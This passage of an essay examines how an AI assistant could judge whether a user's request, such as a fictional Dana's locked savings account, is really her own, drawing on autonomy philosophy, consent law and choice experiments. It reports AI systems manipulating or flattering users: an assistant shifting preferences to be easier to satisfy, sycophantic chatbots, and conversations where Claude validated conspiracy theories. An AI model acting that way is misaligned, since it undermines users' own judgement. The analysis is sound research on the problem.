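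Hypothetical reflection avoids the delay, but it is much harder to establish. Christman admitted that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", because all sorts of irrelevant accidents could affect the imagined situation. If Dana's brother had phoned to ask for a loan just before she thought about the plan, she might have rejected any plan that put her money out of reach. If she had just opened an overdraft notice instead, she might have welcomed the plan. Neither reaction would be much evidence of whether the request is hers.

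The reviewer of Christman's later book raised two further objections. One is that hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement, because people who had never questioned anything about their lives could count as fully autonomous. The other is that it lets outsiders decide what a person would approve of without hearing from her. This fits badly with Christman's emphasis on people speaking for themselves, which the reviewer thinks requires at least some actual reflection.

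The worry about outsiders is more pressing for an override rule. If the assistant decides what Dana would endorse, it regains much of the control the rule was meant to give her. It could approve its own suggestion by predicting that she would come to like it, or dismiss a clear refusal by predicting that she would change her mind after more thought.

What Dana would endorse may also depend on how she reflects. She could think the plan over with a spreadsheet, which would draw her attention to interest and fees, or with her brother, who would remind her of times when the family needed cash quickly. She could start from the late fees or from the freedom she would give up. All of these are reasonable ways to reflect, and her early conclusions may affect which later considerations seem important to her. If one way leads her to approve the plan and another leads her to refuse it, we need a reason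 to prefer one of them before we can say which result is her reflective view.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people cannot forever try to approximate who they would become in ideal conditions, and often have to create themselves now. On this view, when Dana thinks about the account, she may be partly deciding what kind of person to be about money. An assistant that correctly predicts her decision has not made it for her.

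A cautious assistant could treat a request as endorsed only if Dana would approve of it under nearly every reasonable way of reflecting on it. A request to pay her bills on the due date would probably pass. A request to lock up a year's savings might not, in which case the assistant would have to keep to its default until she had reflected on it herself.

### Which self does the reflecting?

Even a user who reflects in the same way each time can reach different answers at different times. Dana may be sure in January that she wants her money locked up, then equally sure in March, when her car breaks down, that she wants it back. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that such reversals are common. For example, when two rewards are both far off, people often plan to wait for the larger, later one, but then choose the smaller one once it is immediately available.

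Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. A simple rule that the latest request overrides earlier ones would favour helping her order it, but Alice gave the first instruction specifically so that the assistant would refuse later requests like this one.

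The choice is harder when the assistant has influenced the user. In another version of the story, the assistant has learned that it can satisfy Alice more by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories illustrates this disagreement with numbers. Every exposure to the theories is worth −100 by his original preferences, even after his conversion, and +100 by his new ones, even for the first exposure. Suppose the system can act three times and doing nothing is always worth 0.

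| Preferences used to judge the result | Do nothing three times | Show the content three times |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bob's original preferences | 0 | −300 |
| His preferences at each moment | 0 | 100 |
| His preferences at the end | 0 | 300 |

Bob rejects the system's conduct before his conversion and endorses it afterwards. If each moment is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, the total favours conversion only because the later exposures make up for the first. If everything is scored by his preferences at the end, even one exposure is an improvement.

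The numbers don't justify siding with original Bob. They could also describe someone who dreads his first physiotherapy session and later values every session, and most of us would side with that person's later self. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable. To prefer one Bob, we have to know something about what happened to him in between.

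The eight definitions of an assistant's aim that Carroll and colleagues compared differ in whose preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The assistant can gain by making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the assistant has even more freedom to change her |
| Those she has at the start | The assistant may stop her from changing her mind, or hold her to an ambition she has come to hate |
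| Those she would have had at each moment without the assistant | The assistant gives up on helping her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the assistant doesn't alter how they develop | The assistant may be able to do little or nothing |
| Those she has now, counting only the next step | The assistant is less capable, and may take quick gains that do harm later |
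| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer must justify the choice, and serving those preferences may still change them |
| Every set she could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only choice left |

An assistant that serves only a user's starting preferences can have an incentive to change them, even though it gets no credit for satisfying the new ones. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that served his starting preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points per step by his new preferences.

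Derek's case is also a problem for the fourth approach in the table. Without the assistant, he would still want to be a poet, so an assistant that served the preferences he would have had anyway would push him in the same direction. The sixth approach fails in a different example, where a system gives users clickbait because they enjoy it at first, although it later makes them lose trust in the recommendations.

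The last approach, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that qualify, it selects one where any change that makes it better under one set of preferences makes it worse under another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies.

Dana asked the assistant to pay her bills on time and to lock up whatever money is left, and this approach would treat the two parts of her request differently. Probably no version of Dana would rather pay late fees, so the assistant could pay the bills. But it could not lock up the remaining money if she might become someone who would rather keep it available. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the approach for this caution, because it always permits inaction and might often leave the assistant with nothing else to recommend.

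Carroll and colleagues point out another limit of their framework. It can use Bob's preferences to evaluate what the system shows him, but not to directly evaluate the change from one set of preferences to the other. Christman wanted people to make that second kind of judgement, about how their desires developed. If the framework included it, Bob could object to his conversion itself, although the converted Bob might still approve of it.

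### Judging from the final standpoint

*Constructive Alignment* includes a formal version of reflective endorsement. Let τ be everything that happens between the user and the assistant up to a chosen time *T*, and let θ_T be the user's preferences at that time. *D*(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied she would be with what happened, judging by those final preferences. It is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The assistant may follow a course of action only if

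*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designer will tolerate.

Bob's case shows how an influenced user can pass. Suppose we measure dissatisfaction as how much better the best alternative would have been, judged by his final preferences. After three exposures, converted Bob values what happened at 300 and being left alone at 0, so his dissatisfaction is zero. It would also have been zero if the system had left him alone. The system would fail only if it showed him the content without converting him, because he would then value what happened at −300. The constraint therefore penalises an assistant that tries to change a user and fails, but not one that succeeds.

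The choice of *T* matters even without manipulation. Dana may be pleased with the locked account after a month, regret it in March when she needs a new gearbox, and be pleased again in December when she gets her savings back. The researchers acknowledge that their version depends on the time of evaluation. They suggest that a designer could require endorsement over a period, or combine regret at different times while giving some of it less weight. Both changes would make it harder to pick a convenient moment, but would not help with Bob, who is satisfied at every moment after his conversion.

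Dana may also approve of her choice more simply because she made it. *Constructive Alignment* reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and to value the rejected option less. The effect was most common when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If Dana had never thought about fixed-term accounts before her assistant proposed one, her initial preference was probably weak or uncertain too. Her later satisfaction is therefore least informative in the cases where the assistant would most want to use it.

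The paper proposes using endorsement together with the limit on total influence described earlier, a limit on conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments, and a rule that the assistant must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, the last rule would protect Bob.

These additions would help Dana less. An assistant could make her care more about thrift without telling her anything false, and could leave her wants, goals and values fully consistent with one another. Only the limit on influence would prevent this.

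### Regret in real conversations

If later approval is weak evidence that a request was the user's own, later regret might seem strong evidence that it wasn't. Sharma and colleagues looked for regret in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model first filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where that potential was moderate or severe, it also checked the transcript for signs that the distortion had happened.

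For actions, these signs included the user expressing regret or resentment about following the assistant's advice. For beliefs, they included things the user had done because of a false belief. The researchers found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations (about 270) and distorted beliefs in 0.048% (about 720). They found no distorted value judgements.

The researchers consider these rates a likely lower bound because they saw each conversation separately and couldn't detect regret from users who never returned to the conversation to mention it. The AI models could also make mistakes. In checks against human ratings, the larger model was within one severity level over 95% of the time, and the filter kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept.

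In the summaries of these conversations, some users regretted sending Claude's drafts, often at once, to partners, former partners or relatives. Others had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of this second group said they still believed the theories, rather than expressing regret. Like Bob, they would probably have endorsed the influence if asked.

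User ratings followed the same pattern in a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations. Those with signs of distorted actions received a thumbs-up much less often than average, while those with signs of distorted beliefs received one more often. The researchers had used expressions of regret to identify many of the conversations with distorted actions, so the low ratings for these are not independent evidence. The high ratings for distorted beliefs are more informative. An operator who used approval to find requests that users don't really endorse would miss many of the people whose judgement the assistant had affected most.

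The absence of expressed regret can be weak evidence that a request was the user's own. Suppose 1,000 users ask for a locked account, and 200 of the requests are not the users' own. Of these 200 users, 10% later tell the assistant that they regret the request, compared with 2% of the other 800. In total, 36 users express regret, and 20 of them (about 56%) made requests that weren't their own. Of the 964 who express no regret, 180 (about 19%) also made requests that weren't their own, which is only slightly below the 20% among all users.

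The 16 users who regretted requests that were their own also matter. People often regret a decision only because it turned out badly. Even if Dana had wanted a locked account for years, she might regret getting one when her car broke down. Many of the regretted messages in Sharma and colleagues' study led to rejection, arguments or damaged relationships, and some senders might not have regretted their messages if they had worked.

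What someone regrets can help to separate these cases. "I should have kept some money for repairs" is a complaint about the result, whereas "I never wanted this, you talked me into it" is about where the request came from. Regret is more informative if it comes before the user knows how things turned out. Some users in the study said they regretted their messages instantly, but this doesn't prove that the wish to send them came from Claude, because people can also regret impulses that were entirely their own.

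### Building endorsement into training

An assistant has to decide whether to act before it can know whether the user will regret the result, so it must predict her view. Its training affects what it learns to predict. Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of their responses. Carroll and colleagues compare this to serving the preferences a person ends up with, because people rate a response after it may have influenced them. Without further precautions, a model may learn to win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

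Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores an assistant's responses during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, such as telling users what to do instead of helping them work out their own values. They generated 32 responses to each prompt and selected the highest-scoring ones. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the share of disempowering responses much. This model, which the developer had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither strongly encouraged such responses nor reliably discouraged them. The prompts were not typical of real use, and the AI model that classified the responses was sometimes inconsistent.

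A developer can also write down how it wants an assistant to behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and they say the document plays a crucial role in Claude's training. A developer could use a similar document to tell an assistant to act only on requests that users would endorse on reflection.

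Such an instruction would leave the assistant a lot of room to choose its own answer. If it predicts what Dana will think in six months, it can make the prediction come true by influencing her in the meantime. To prevent this, the developer would have to specify whether the endorsement must come from Dana as she was before the assistant began to influence her, or from a later Dana who knows what it did. But the earlier Dana may never have considered the question, and the later Dana may approve of what the assistant did because it taught her to.

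## Would the user still ask after seeing the alternatives?

In the alternatives test, the assistant shows Dana the other options and sees whether she still asks for the locked account. This might take her thirty seconds, which is quicker than waiting for her to reflect. She also gives the answer herself, so the assistant can't choose it for her, as it could if it were predicting what she would think.

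The test also addresses a specific fault in how the request arose. When Dana agreed, the assistant had described just one plan, so she could compare it only with whatever else came to mind. Showing her the other options fixes that, but it doesn't correct for any influence the assistant has had on what she wants. If it has spent a year teaching her to value thrift, she will probably pick the locked account whatever the alternatives are.

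### What doctors have to disclose

British law gives doctors a similar duty. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the patient was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Her doctor did not mention the 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal delivery, because she thought the patient would then ask for a caesarean section. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. Dana's assistant would be acting like this doctor if it left out an ordinary savings account because it expected Dana to prefer one.

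People need to hear about the alternatives as well as the risks of a single option. Medical Protection's *Consent and alternative treatment options* describes Mrs Birch, who consented to an angiography with a 1% risk of stroke. The judge did not think the decision to perform it was negligent, but Mrs Birch won her claim because nobody had discussed alternatives with her, such as an MRI scan.

The harder problem is who decides which alternatives are reasonable. Hamblen and Burrows (2024), in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, imagine a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, of which the doctor considers four reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports her, she need not mention the other six. But she must describe all four, not just the ones she prefers, and also the option of no treatment if that is reasonable. The family bringing the case argued that this would undermine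 the patient's right to choose. The judges replied that identifying suitable treatments is a matter of professional skill. They also wanted to avoid bombarding patients with information, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *McCulloch* (2023).

A doctor who shortens the list therefore has to meet a standard she didn't set. Dana's assistant would need a comparable outside check. Without one, it could keep her from choosing certain plans by classifying them as unreasonable.

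*Decision making and consent*, the guidance for doctors from the UK's medical regulator (the GMC), also covers how to present options. Doctors must try to be objective, should be aware of how their own preferences might affect their language, and must not pressure a patient to accept their advice. They must mention the option of taking no action.

### Dana's menu

Suppose the assistant shows Dana these four options before it moves any money:

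1. **No change.** Dana keeps paying her own bills.
2. **Reminders.** The assistant messages her three days before each bill is due.
3. **A three-month trial.** The assistant pays the bills and moves whatever is left into a savings account that she can draw on at any time.
4. **Full delegation.** The assistant pays the bills and locks up whatever is left for a year, as it first proposed.

The wording of the options can affect Dana's choice. The assistant could accurately describe the first option as "keep control of your own bills" or as "keep risking late fees". Since it has already recommended full delegation, it is a poor choice to write the other three descriptions. The order can also affect her choice, because she may stop reading at the first option that sounds acceptable. If the assistant shows her the list on the same exhausting evening, that can spoil the test too, since she may choose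 the plan she has already heard about because it takes the least effort to understand.

If Dana chooses full delegation, her request passes because she is still asking for it. If she chooses the trial, her request for the locked account fails, but she still wants the assistant to pay her bills, since both plans include that. Her request for the trial is also a prompted request, because the assistant put the trial on the list. That matters less than with the locked account, since the trial lets her take her money back whenever she likes.

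Some replies are harder to interpret. If Dana says "Whatever you think is best," she leaves the comparison to the assistant. She is entitled to do that, but she hasn't compared the options herself, so the assistant shouldn't count her reply as a pass. "I already said yes" could come from someone with a firm preference or from someone who is tired of being asked.

### How the list can decide the result

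Suppose Dana likes the trial best, then full delegation (the locked account), then reminders, then no change. She drops her request for the locked account if the assistant lists the trial, but repeats it if the assistant leaves the trial out. Her preferences and the history of her request are the same in both cases, so the assistant can decide the test's result by including or omitting one option.

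Showing Dana every alternative doesn't work either. Some other bank probably offers a locked account that pays 0.1% more, and she would prefer it. Her original request would then strictly fail the test, even though she still wants her savings out of reach. A sensible list would contain options that differ in whatever made the assistant hesitate. Here that is Dana's access to her money, so the list should include at least one plan that lets her get it back.

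A list can also change what people prefer. In the decoy effect, adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option more popular. Suppose Dana is choosing between a 12-month locked account paying 4% and an ordinary account paying 2%, and the assistant adds an 18-month locked account paying 3.5%. The new account locks her money up for longer than the 12-month account and pays less, so she has no reason to choose it. But it does pay more than the ordinary account. Seeing it might make the 12-month account look better to her.

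*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports this effect in choices between two gambles. One offered a 73% chance of $197 and the other a 28% chance of $516. Only 14% of people chose the riskier gamble. When the researchers added a decoy, a 23% chance of $507, that share rose to 28%.

The effect disappeared when they replaced the percentages with partly shaded wheels. In 19 further studies, people chose between options such as drinks they could taste or hotel rooms shown in photographs, and a decoy never reliably helped the option it resembled. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports that only 11 of 91 attempts reliably produced the effect, and that pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions weakened it. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues,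 2025) does report the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain, but it changed preferences by only about 1%.

Decoys are therefore a smaller worry than omissions for most of Dana's menu, which describes different ways of living with her bills. They are a bigger worry when the assistant compares accounts by interest rate and term, because it describes those options only in numbers, as in the gambles where the effect was large.

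### Can the assistant help the user compare?

An assistant could try to counter such effects by discussing the options with the user. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which studies how people make decisions, tested this idea in August 2025. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (BIT, 2025) reports that 3,793 adults in the UK and the US answered questions designed to trigger familiar biases. One group had no help, and another could choose to consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini model. Two more groups had to message a chatbot before answering. The chatbot gave one of these groups ordinary advice. For the other, the reflective group, BIT had instructed it to ask questions instead of giving answers.

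The decoy question was about a magazine subscription that cost $59 for online access or $125 for print and online. Half the participants also saw a print-only option for $125, which was obviously worse than getting both for the same price. A sunk-cost question tested whether people would keep a hotel meeting room because they had already paid for it, even though a better room was free. An outcome-bias question tested whether taxi drivers would abandon the more punctual of two routes after one unlucky trip.

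The table shows how much the biasing detail changed people's choices, in percentage points, calculated from BIT's regression results. For the decoy question, the figure is the fall in the share choosing the $59 subscription. Smaller numbers are better.

| Bias | No chatbot | Optional chatbot | Required chatbot, ordinary advice | Required chatbot, reflective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Decoy | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |
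| Sunk cost | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |

Required ordinary advice roughly halved the sunk-cost effect and cut outcome bias by more than two-thirds. It also worked well on a fourth bias, anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. But it tripled the effect of the decoy. BIT's own testing suggested that this happened because the chatbot could recognise the print-only option as a decoy and explain that it pushed people towards the bundle, yet still recommend the bundle as the most logical choice on a direct comparison.

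The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, but it did make some people's moral judgements more consistent. BIT asked whether it was acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man in front of it. Among people who saw the switching case first, those with the reflective chatbot gave more similar answers to the two cases. Reflection of this kind might help Dana notice that two of her wishes conflict, but it didn't make people less sensitive to which options they were shown.

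These results need some caution. In the group without a chatbot, the decoy drew people away from the $59 subscription but did not increase the share choosing the bundle, so it failed to produce the standard effect. Also, 94% of that group finished, compared with 70% of those who had to take ordinary advice and 65% of the reflective group. BIT calculated that, on worst-case assumptions about who dropped out, some of the differences in results between groups could shrink substantially or reverse.

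Ordinary advice helped most when one answer was better by the question's own criteria, such as the route that made fewer drivers late. Dana's question of whether to lock up her savings has no such answer. The magazine question is the closest of the four to hers because it also depends on what a person wants, and in that case the advice made people more sensitive to the menu of options.

### Telling the user about the influence

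The assistant could instead tell Dana how it influenced her without offering new options, so nobody has to choose which alternatives to show her. It might say, "I suggested this when you were tired, and I described only one plan. Do you still want it?" This test works only if people can discount an influence once they know about it, and the people warned in the autocomplete experiments did not.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested the assumption on personal decisions. A sycophantic AI system flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had instructions to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation, which took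 one of three forms:

- a statement that the chatbot was AI, not human
- a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a further sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain statement made no detectable difference. Both warnings made people slightly less likely to trust the chatbot, see it as objective and want to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. People felt just as understood and cared for as they did without a label.

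None of the labels reliably changed how strongly people believed they were right, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the data are compatible with the strongest warning reducing people's belief that they were right by up to about 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worth detecting. Still, an operator who measured only trust would have concluded that the warnings worked. Dana could similarly become more suspicious of her assistant and still want the account it had recommended.

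A general banner may be easy to ignore, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not think such a warning applies to them. Telling Dana exactly what happened to her might do more. An earlier experiment came close to this and also let people choose again from all the options. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care. Some received a form with answers favouring comfort already ticked, and others received one with answers favouring prolonging life already ticked. Averaged over five treatments, 46.9% of the first group chose comfort, compared with 30.2% of the second.

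The researchers then told everyone about the ticked answers, and that other participants had received the opposite ones, before asking them all to choose again on a form with nothing ticked. The figures were now 47.3% and 36.3%, a gap of 11 percentage points, down from 17. About two-thirds of the influence therefore remained after the disclosure and the neutral form. Some people may have wanted to be consistent, or may have found reasons for their first answer while giving it. The ticked answers made no difference to people's overall goal, which was comfort for more than three-quarters of them. The assistant's first suggestion may likewise matter less if Dana already has a firm view about saving.

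### Making the menu harder to rig

Randomising the order would stop the assistant from always putting its favourite option first. It would also let an operator measure how much the order matters. If 60% of users choose full delegation when it comes first and 40% when it comes last, at least 20% of users would answer differently if the order changed. But the operator still can't tell whether Dana is one of them, and randomising the order doesn't add options missing from the list.

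A fixed menu written by somebody else deals with omissions better. A consumer organisation could require every assistant that proposes a locked account to show the same few alternatives in the same words. The assistant could then no longer leave out the ordinary account or invent a decoy. This suits common decisions about money, where many people face similar choices, but it suits other requests less well, such as sending a former partner a message the assistant has drafted. Even for Dana, a standard menu would omit lending the money to her brother, which may be the alternative she cares about most, so she should be able to add her own options. Whoever writes the menu gains the power that the assistant loses, so a bank that sells locked accounts shouldn't write it.

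Always including "no change" among the options is the easiest safeguard to adopt. The strongest reason to include it is that without it, Dana can choose only how to accept help, not whether to accept it. The option can also affect her answer when she doesn't choose it, since *Rejectable Choice Sets* argues that people may choose differently among the other options when they are free to reject them all. This effect is a reason to include "no change", because Dana is free to refuse, and her choice is worse evidence of what she wants if she believes she must pick something.

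The assistant also has to accept "no change" as an answer. If it offers new alternatives each time Dana declines, it can keep changing them until Dana chooses the locked account.

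## Could the user give reasons that did not come from the assistant?

Dana could pick the locked account from a fair list of options without being able to say why she wants it. Under the independent-reasons test, the assistant asks her why, and her request is her own if she can give reasons that the assistant did not supply.

A good suggestion from the assistant can become the user's own under this test, but not under the counterfactual test. Suppose Dana had never heard of fixed-term accounts until the assistant described one. When it asks why she wants the account, she says, "My brother borrowed $200 in May that I couldn't spare. I can't say no to him when the money is just sitting there." She would not have asked for the account without the suggestion, but her reason for wanting it did not come from the assistant, which had said nothing about her brother.

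### Responding to reasons and answering for a choice

Some philosophers define autonomy by how a person handles reasons, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and with Susan Wolf, among others. On their accounts, a person governs herself only if her motives, or the mental processes that produce them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. Dana would fail this requirement if she would ask for the account whether it paid 4% or nothing, and whether her rent was due tomorrow or next month, even if she sincerely approved of her request.

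A factual mistake can also undermine a person's authority over what she does. Suppose Dana wants to be prudent and agrees to the account because she wrongly thinks she can withdraw the money in an emergency. The encyclopedia suggests that someone like her has, in a sense, not authorised what she is doing, because she authorised only something prudent.

*A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) treats authenticity as secondary to a person's capacity to recognise and pursue what really matters. The dissertation also describes independence of mind, which some philosophers think autonomy requires. People who have it form their attitudes from their own appreciation of the world, and not just because somebody else recommends them.

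The standard example is Thomas Hill's deferential wife, whom Knutzen discusses. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and tends not to form interests of her own, and she is proud to live this way. If self-government requires only that she approve of her motives, she governs herself. Andrea Westlund thinks approval is not enough, because self-governing people must also be ready to answer for their commitments when challenged. A wife who defends her deference, perhaps by appealing to her religion, can meet this standard, but one who can only repeat that her husband wants it does not.

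Westlund's view suits assistants well because it allows delegation. If Dana says, "My sister has used this for two years and hasn't paid a late fee since," she is answering for her decision to rely on the assistant, even if she can't explain how the plan works.

But these views support asking Dana for reasons much more clearly than they support rejecting reasons the assistant gave her. If she understands that the account pays 4% and wants it for that reason, she is responding to a reason, whoever told her about the rate. The argument for requiring independent reasons has to be that they are better evidence of her own thinking. When Dana repeats the assistant's words, the assistant can't tell whether she has weighed them or only remembered them. If she brings up her brother, she has at least connected the plan to her own life.

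### Three meanings of "independent"

A reason might count as independent because nobody mentioned it in the conversation, because the user already held it, or because it actually motivates the user. A reason can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose the assistant told Dana that its plan would save her time, and the assistant now asks why she agreed. The table shows three answers she might give.

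| Dana's answer | Absent from the conversation? | Held before it? | Actually moves her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It saves time," as the assistant said | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| A missed payment last year, which has worried her ever since | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same missed payment, which she had shrugged off and which played no part in her decision | Yes | No | No |

The assistant can most easily check whether a reason is absent from the conversation, because it can search the chat log. But this standard excludes "it saves time" even if Dana has complained for years about spending her evenings on bills. It also lets the missed payment count when she mentions it only because she feels she ought to say something.

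To check whether she held the reason beforehand, the assistant must find an old record or trust her memory. Knowing that she missed the payment last year isn't enough, because she may not have seen it as a reason to hand over her bills until the assistant offered to take them.

We most want to know whether the reason motivates Dana. The chat log can't settle that, because she might type exactly the same sentence about the missed payment whether or not it does.

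The reason also has to support the part of the request that needs permission. A missed payment is a good reason to let the assistant pay Dana's bills, but not to lock up the money left over. If she missed the payment because she was short of cash, that is a reason to keep some money available. An assistant that accepted any new reason for any part of the plan could treat her worry about bills as permission to lock up her savings.

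### Reasons that people make up

People can sincerely give reasons that had little to do with their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 81 students memorised word pairs and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers, such as "ocean" and "moon" for Tide. On average, these hints raised the share of students giving the expected answer from 10% to 20%, so at least half of the expected answers given after a hint depended on it.

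Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when the researchers asked them to explain their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. "My mother uses Tide" is much like Dana's missed payment. It may well be true, the student knew it before the experiment, and nobody had suggested it, so it would pass a test that only checked where the reason came from.

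In another of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by considering what would plausibly cause them, not by observing what did. On this view, their explanations are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A missed payment is a plausible cause of wanting help with bills, so Dana may mention it whether or not it influenced her. She is less likely to mention that she was tired or that the assistant described only one plan.

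The researchers chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, but their own predictions were no better than the participants' explanations. They acknowledged that a hint could be necessary for an answer without being its main cause, and that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Critics later disputed the statistics in some of this work and argued that people have access to some causes of their behaviour.

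These studies compared groups, so they could seldom prove that a particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

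People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said the interviews confirmed that people had really missed the swaps and weren't just afraid to mention them.

Participants' explanations for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for the faces they had chosen. Some people cited features that only the swapped face had, so these could not have been their reasons for choosing. Others described their original choice, for example by saying they had liked the woman's smile when the picture in their hand showed someone solemn.

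The effect extends beyond faces to taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped samples of jam and tea before people tasted or smelled their choice again and explained it. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, a paper on investments and pensions, notes that many people in earlier experiments missed such changes even after researchers accounted for attention, engagement and social pressure.

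In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried a version with AI-written text. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. On four of these trials, the page where they explained their choice showed the response they had rejected. They detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. But some people who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice.

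These experiments show that someone can give a confident, detailed reason for a choice they never made. They are much weaker evidence of how often people invent reasons in ordinary life, where nobody secretly swaps their choices. The stakes were also low, and Dana would probably give more attention to a year's savings than to a spoonful of jam. Still, the assistant can't treat a fluent explanation as proof that the stated reason motivated her.

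### Telling one's own ideas from an AI's

Dana may also forget where a reason came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people proposed solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They had a chatbot's help with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, the researchers showed them the sentences and asked whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with AI support. The table gives the estimated chance that someone who remembered working on a solution was right about where the idea came from.

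| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---:|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Participant | With AI | 64% |
| With AI | With AI | 79% |
| With AI | Participant | 38% |

When people had taken an idea from the chatbot and written a sentence about it themselves, they usually remembered the idea as their own. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers showed people only the sentence, so they may have recognised their own writing and assumed the idea was theirs too.

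A test that relies on Dana's memory has a serious problem if she takes the assistant's idea and fills in details from her own life. She will give the kind of answer that does well on the test, and she may also be among the users most likely to believe, a week later, that she thought of the idea herself.

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated AI assistant, and analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what to say, so they began by asking themselves whether they agreed. When they accepted a suggestion, they often went on to support it with examples from their own lives.

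One participant accepted two general sentences from the AI and then added a personal experience, explaining, "I wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it." Another admitted that they would not have thought of topics such as misinformation without the AI. Participants still felt in control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. One denied any influence because they had turned down some suggestions.

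Their experiences were real, and a reason someone finds after agreeing to a plan can still be a good one. Dana might say yes because she is tired, then realise the next day that the account would solve the problem with her brother. If that is why she now wants the account, she is responding to a reason.

We should worry that she might have found an equally good reason for the opposite plan. If the assistant had recommended keeping her cash available, she might have remembered the month when her car broke down. The assistant could therefore ask for her best reason for the locked account and her best reason against it. This fits the reasons-responsive accounts, which require sensitivity to reasons on both sides. If she can say what would be bad about the plan and why she wants it anyway, that is better evidence that the request is her own than a list of the plan's benefits.

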